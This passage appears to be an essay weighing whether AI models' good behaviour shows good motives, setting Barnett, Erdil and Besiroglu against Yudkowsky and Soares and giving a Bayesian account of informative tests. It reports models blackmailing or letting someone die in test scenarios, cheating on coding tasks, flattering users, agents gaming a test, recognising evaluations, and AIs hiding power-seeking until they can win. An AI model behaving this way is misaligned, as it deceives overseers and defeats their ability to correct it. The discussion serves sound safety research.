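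When Claude supported what a user wanted, it expressed one of the user's own values 20.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was tact or flattery. Claude's disagreements with users are more informative. It strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of conversations, often when users wanted harmful material and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". In those conversations, it repeated the user's values only 1.2% of the time and was more likely to state its own principles openly.

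A model that only reflected its users would not refuse their harmful requests, so Claude's conduct has some source besides the person it is talking to. But Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests, so the refusals are expected and don't show whether it would refuse in situations the training had not covered.

### Whether good behaviour is evidence of good motives

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think we can learn a good deal about motives from behaviour like Claude's. They write that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, often after giving them new tools. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that AIs would plot to kill everyone, but people rarely, if ever, catch one doing so.

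Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that language models are "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train them to imitate people and then to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about what is going on inside them. A model might produce kind words for many reasons, just as an actress playing a drunk may be sober. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of these reasons would lead to disaster if a powerful AI acted on them.

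Barnett and colleagues object that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone. Even if most possible motives for sharing cookies aren't generous, nobody suspects her without specific evidence.

They are right that counting possible motives doesn't tell us which are likely. But we trust the coworker partly because we have known many people, and hardly any of them were poisoners. We have no similar experience of what usually lies behind an AI's friendliness. Its developers also trained it to be friendly, whereas nobody spent months adjusting the coworker's brain to make her act that way.

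Bayes' rule makes it clearer when good behaviour is informative. Let *D* mean that a model has decent motives, *R* that it is only playing a role, and *E* the behaviour we observe. Then

*P*(*D* | *E*) / *P*(*R* | *E*) = [*P*(*D*) / *P*(*R*)] × [*P*(*E* | *D*) / *P*(*E* | *R*)]

Suppose a decent model and a role-player would both behave well 99.9% of the time in ordinary chats. Good behaviour is then equally likely from either, so a million good chats would not change the odds that a model is decent. Now suppose researchers find situations unlike the training, in which bad behaviour would benefit the model and it has no reason to think anyone is watching. If a decent model behaves well in 95% of these and a role-player in 50%, each good result multiplies the odds of decency by 1.9, and ten independent good results multiply them by about 600. A single bad result divides them by ten.

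These numbers are invented, but they show that the variety of situations matters more than the number of conversations. The strongest part of Barnett and colleagues' case is their appeal to variety. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a new request for a wedding speech adds no relevant variety, because the model gains nothing by writing it badly. A role-player that recognised the researchers' tests would also behave well in them, which would bring the fraction back towards 1. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the blackmail test.

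Barnett and colleagues also argue that training shapes motives as well as behaviour. Evolution could influence human motives only through genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly, so Barnett and colleagues expect a closer link between what developers train for and what they get. They compare this to raising a child in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is wrong. The child will very probably come to think so too.

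This is a good reason to doubt comparisons between AI training and evolution, but the example of the child assumes a learner with human drives. If Byrnes is right that people absorb the norms around them because approval feels good, then the child's upbringing depends on a drive that a language model may lack.

### Human failings or alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares think several cases of bad behaviour by language models fit a theory of alien drives. Their examples include models that blackmailed people or chose to let somebody die in invented scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok praising Hitler, and chatbots that flattered users or drove them deeper into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

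They are probably right about most of the list. But people have done nearly everything at some time, so a theory that counts any behaviour with a human precedent as human is hard to refute. A more useful test is whether a model's faults occur together, and in the same circumstances, as they do in people. A man who flatters his boss usually wants something from him, so we can predict that he will stop when the boss retires. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's flattery follows a pattern like that. Cheung and colleagues found a small fault in models that people don't seem to share, a preference for "no", though it looks more like a verbal habit than a drive.

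Later events have made the essay's claim about rarity harder to rely on. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting with tools over a long period, and they behaved much worse than one would guess from chats about marketing copy. They were mostly trying to game a test, though, not to kill anyone, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward gaming as one of the more plausible risks.

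A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that an AI could be dangerous without alien preferences. People already want different things, and this reader thinks that making one person superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster. Barnett and colleagues had argued that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. Both arguments depend on which humans the AI resembles.

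Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to discount present behaviour. They think the hardest problem is the change from an AI too weak to defeat humanity to one that could. An AI that wants power has no reason to reveal it before it can win. Another reader similarly argued that current models may not be capable of the kind of deception people fear, so its absence proves little. Barnett and colleagues expect a gradual change. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but still couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time between those two levels of power, when people can notice and fix problems.

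If they are right, the intermediate period should produce useful evidence. Their view would gain support if more capable models kept behaving well in unfamiliar situations where they could benefit from causing harm, and if that behavior survived long training on tasks that reward only results. It would gain more support if researchers looked inside the models and found the same processes at work whether or not a model believed it was being tested. Failures should also become rarer as developers fix them, including kinds that nobody had specifically trained against.

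Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if models' good behaviour depended on believing that someone was watching, or if models became less trustworthy as they became able to get away with more. Preferences that no group of people has would also support it, if they stayed the same across many wordings and affected what the model did. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives don't yet meet that standard, because its preference for some lives over others disappeared when it had the option of expressing no preference.

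People should take some of these tests too. Researchers could hire bookkeepers for a week and give them and a set of AI agents the same accounts and the same chance to hide a costly mistake. If the agents hid it more often than the bookkeepers did, the agents' polite answers to questionnaires would not reassure us much. If the agents hid it less often, we would still have to ask whether either group had noticed the test.
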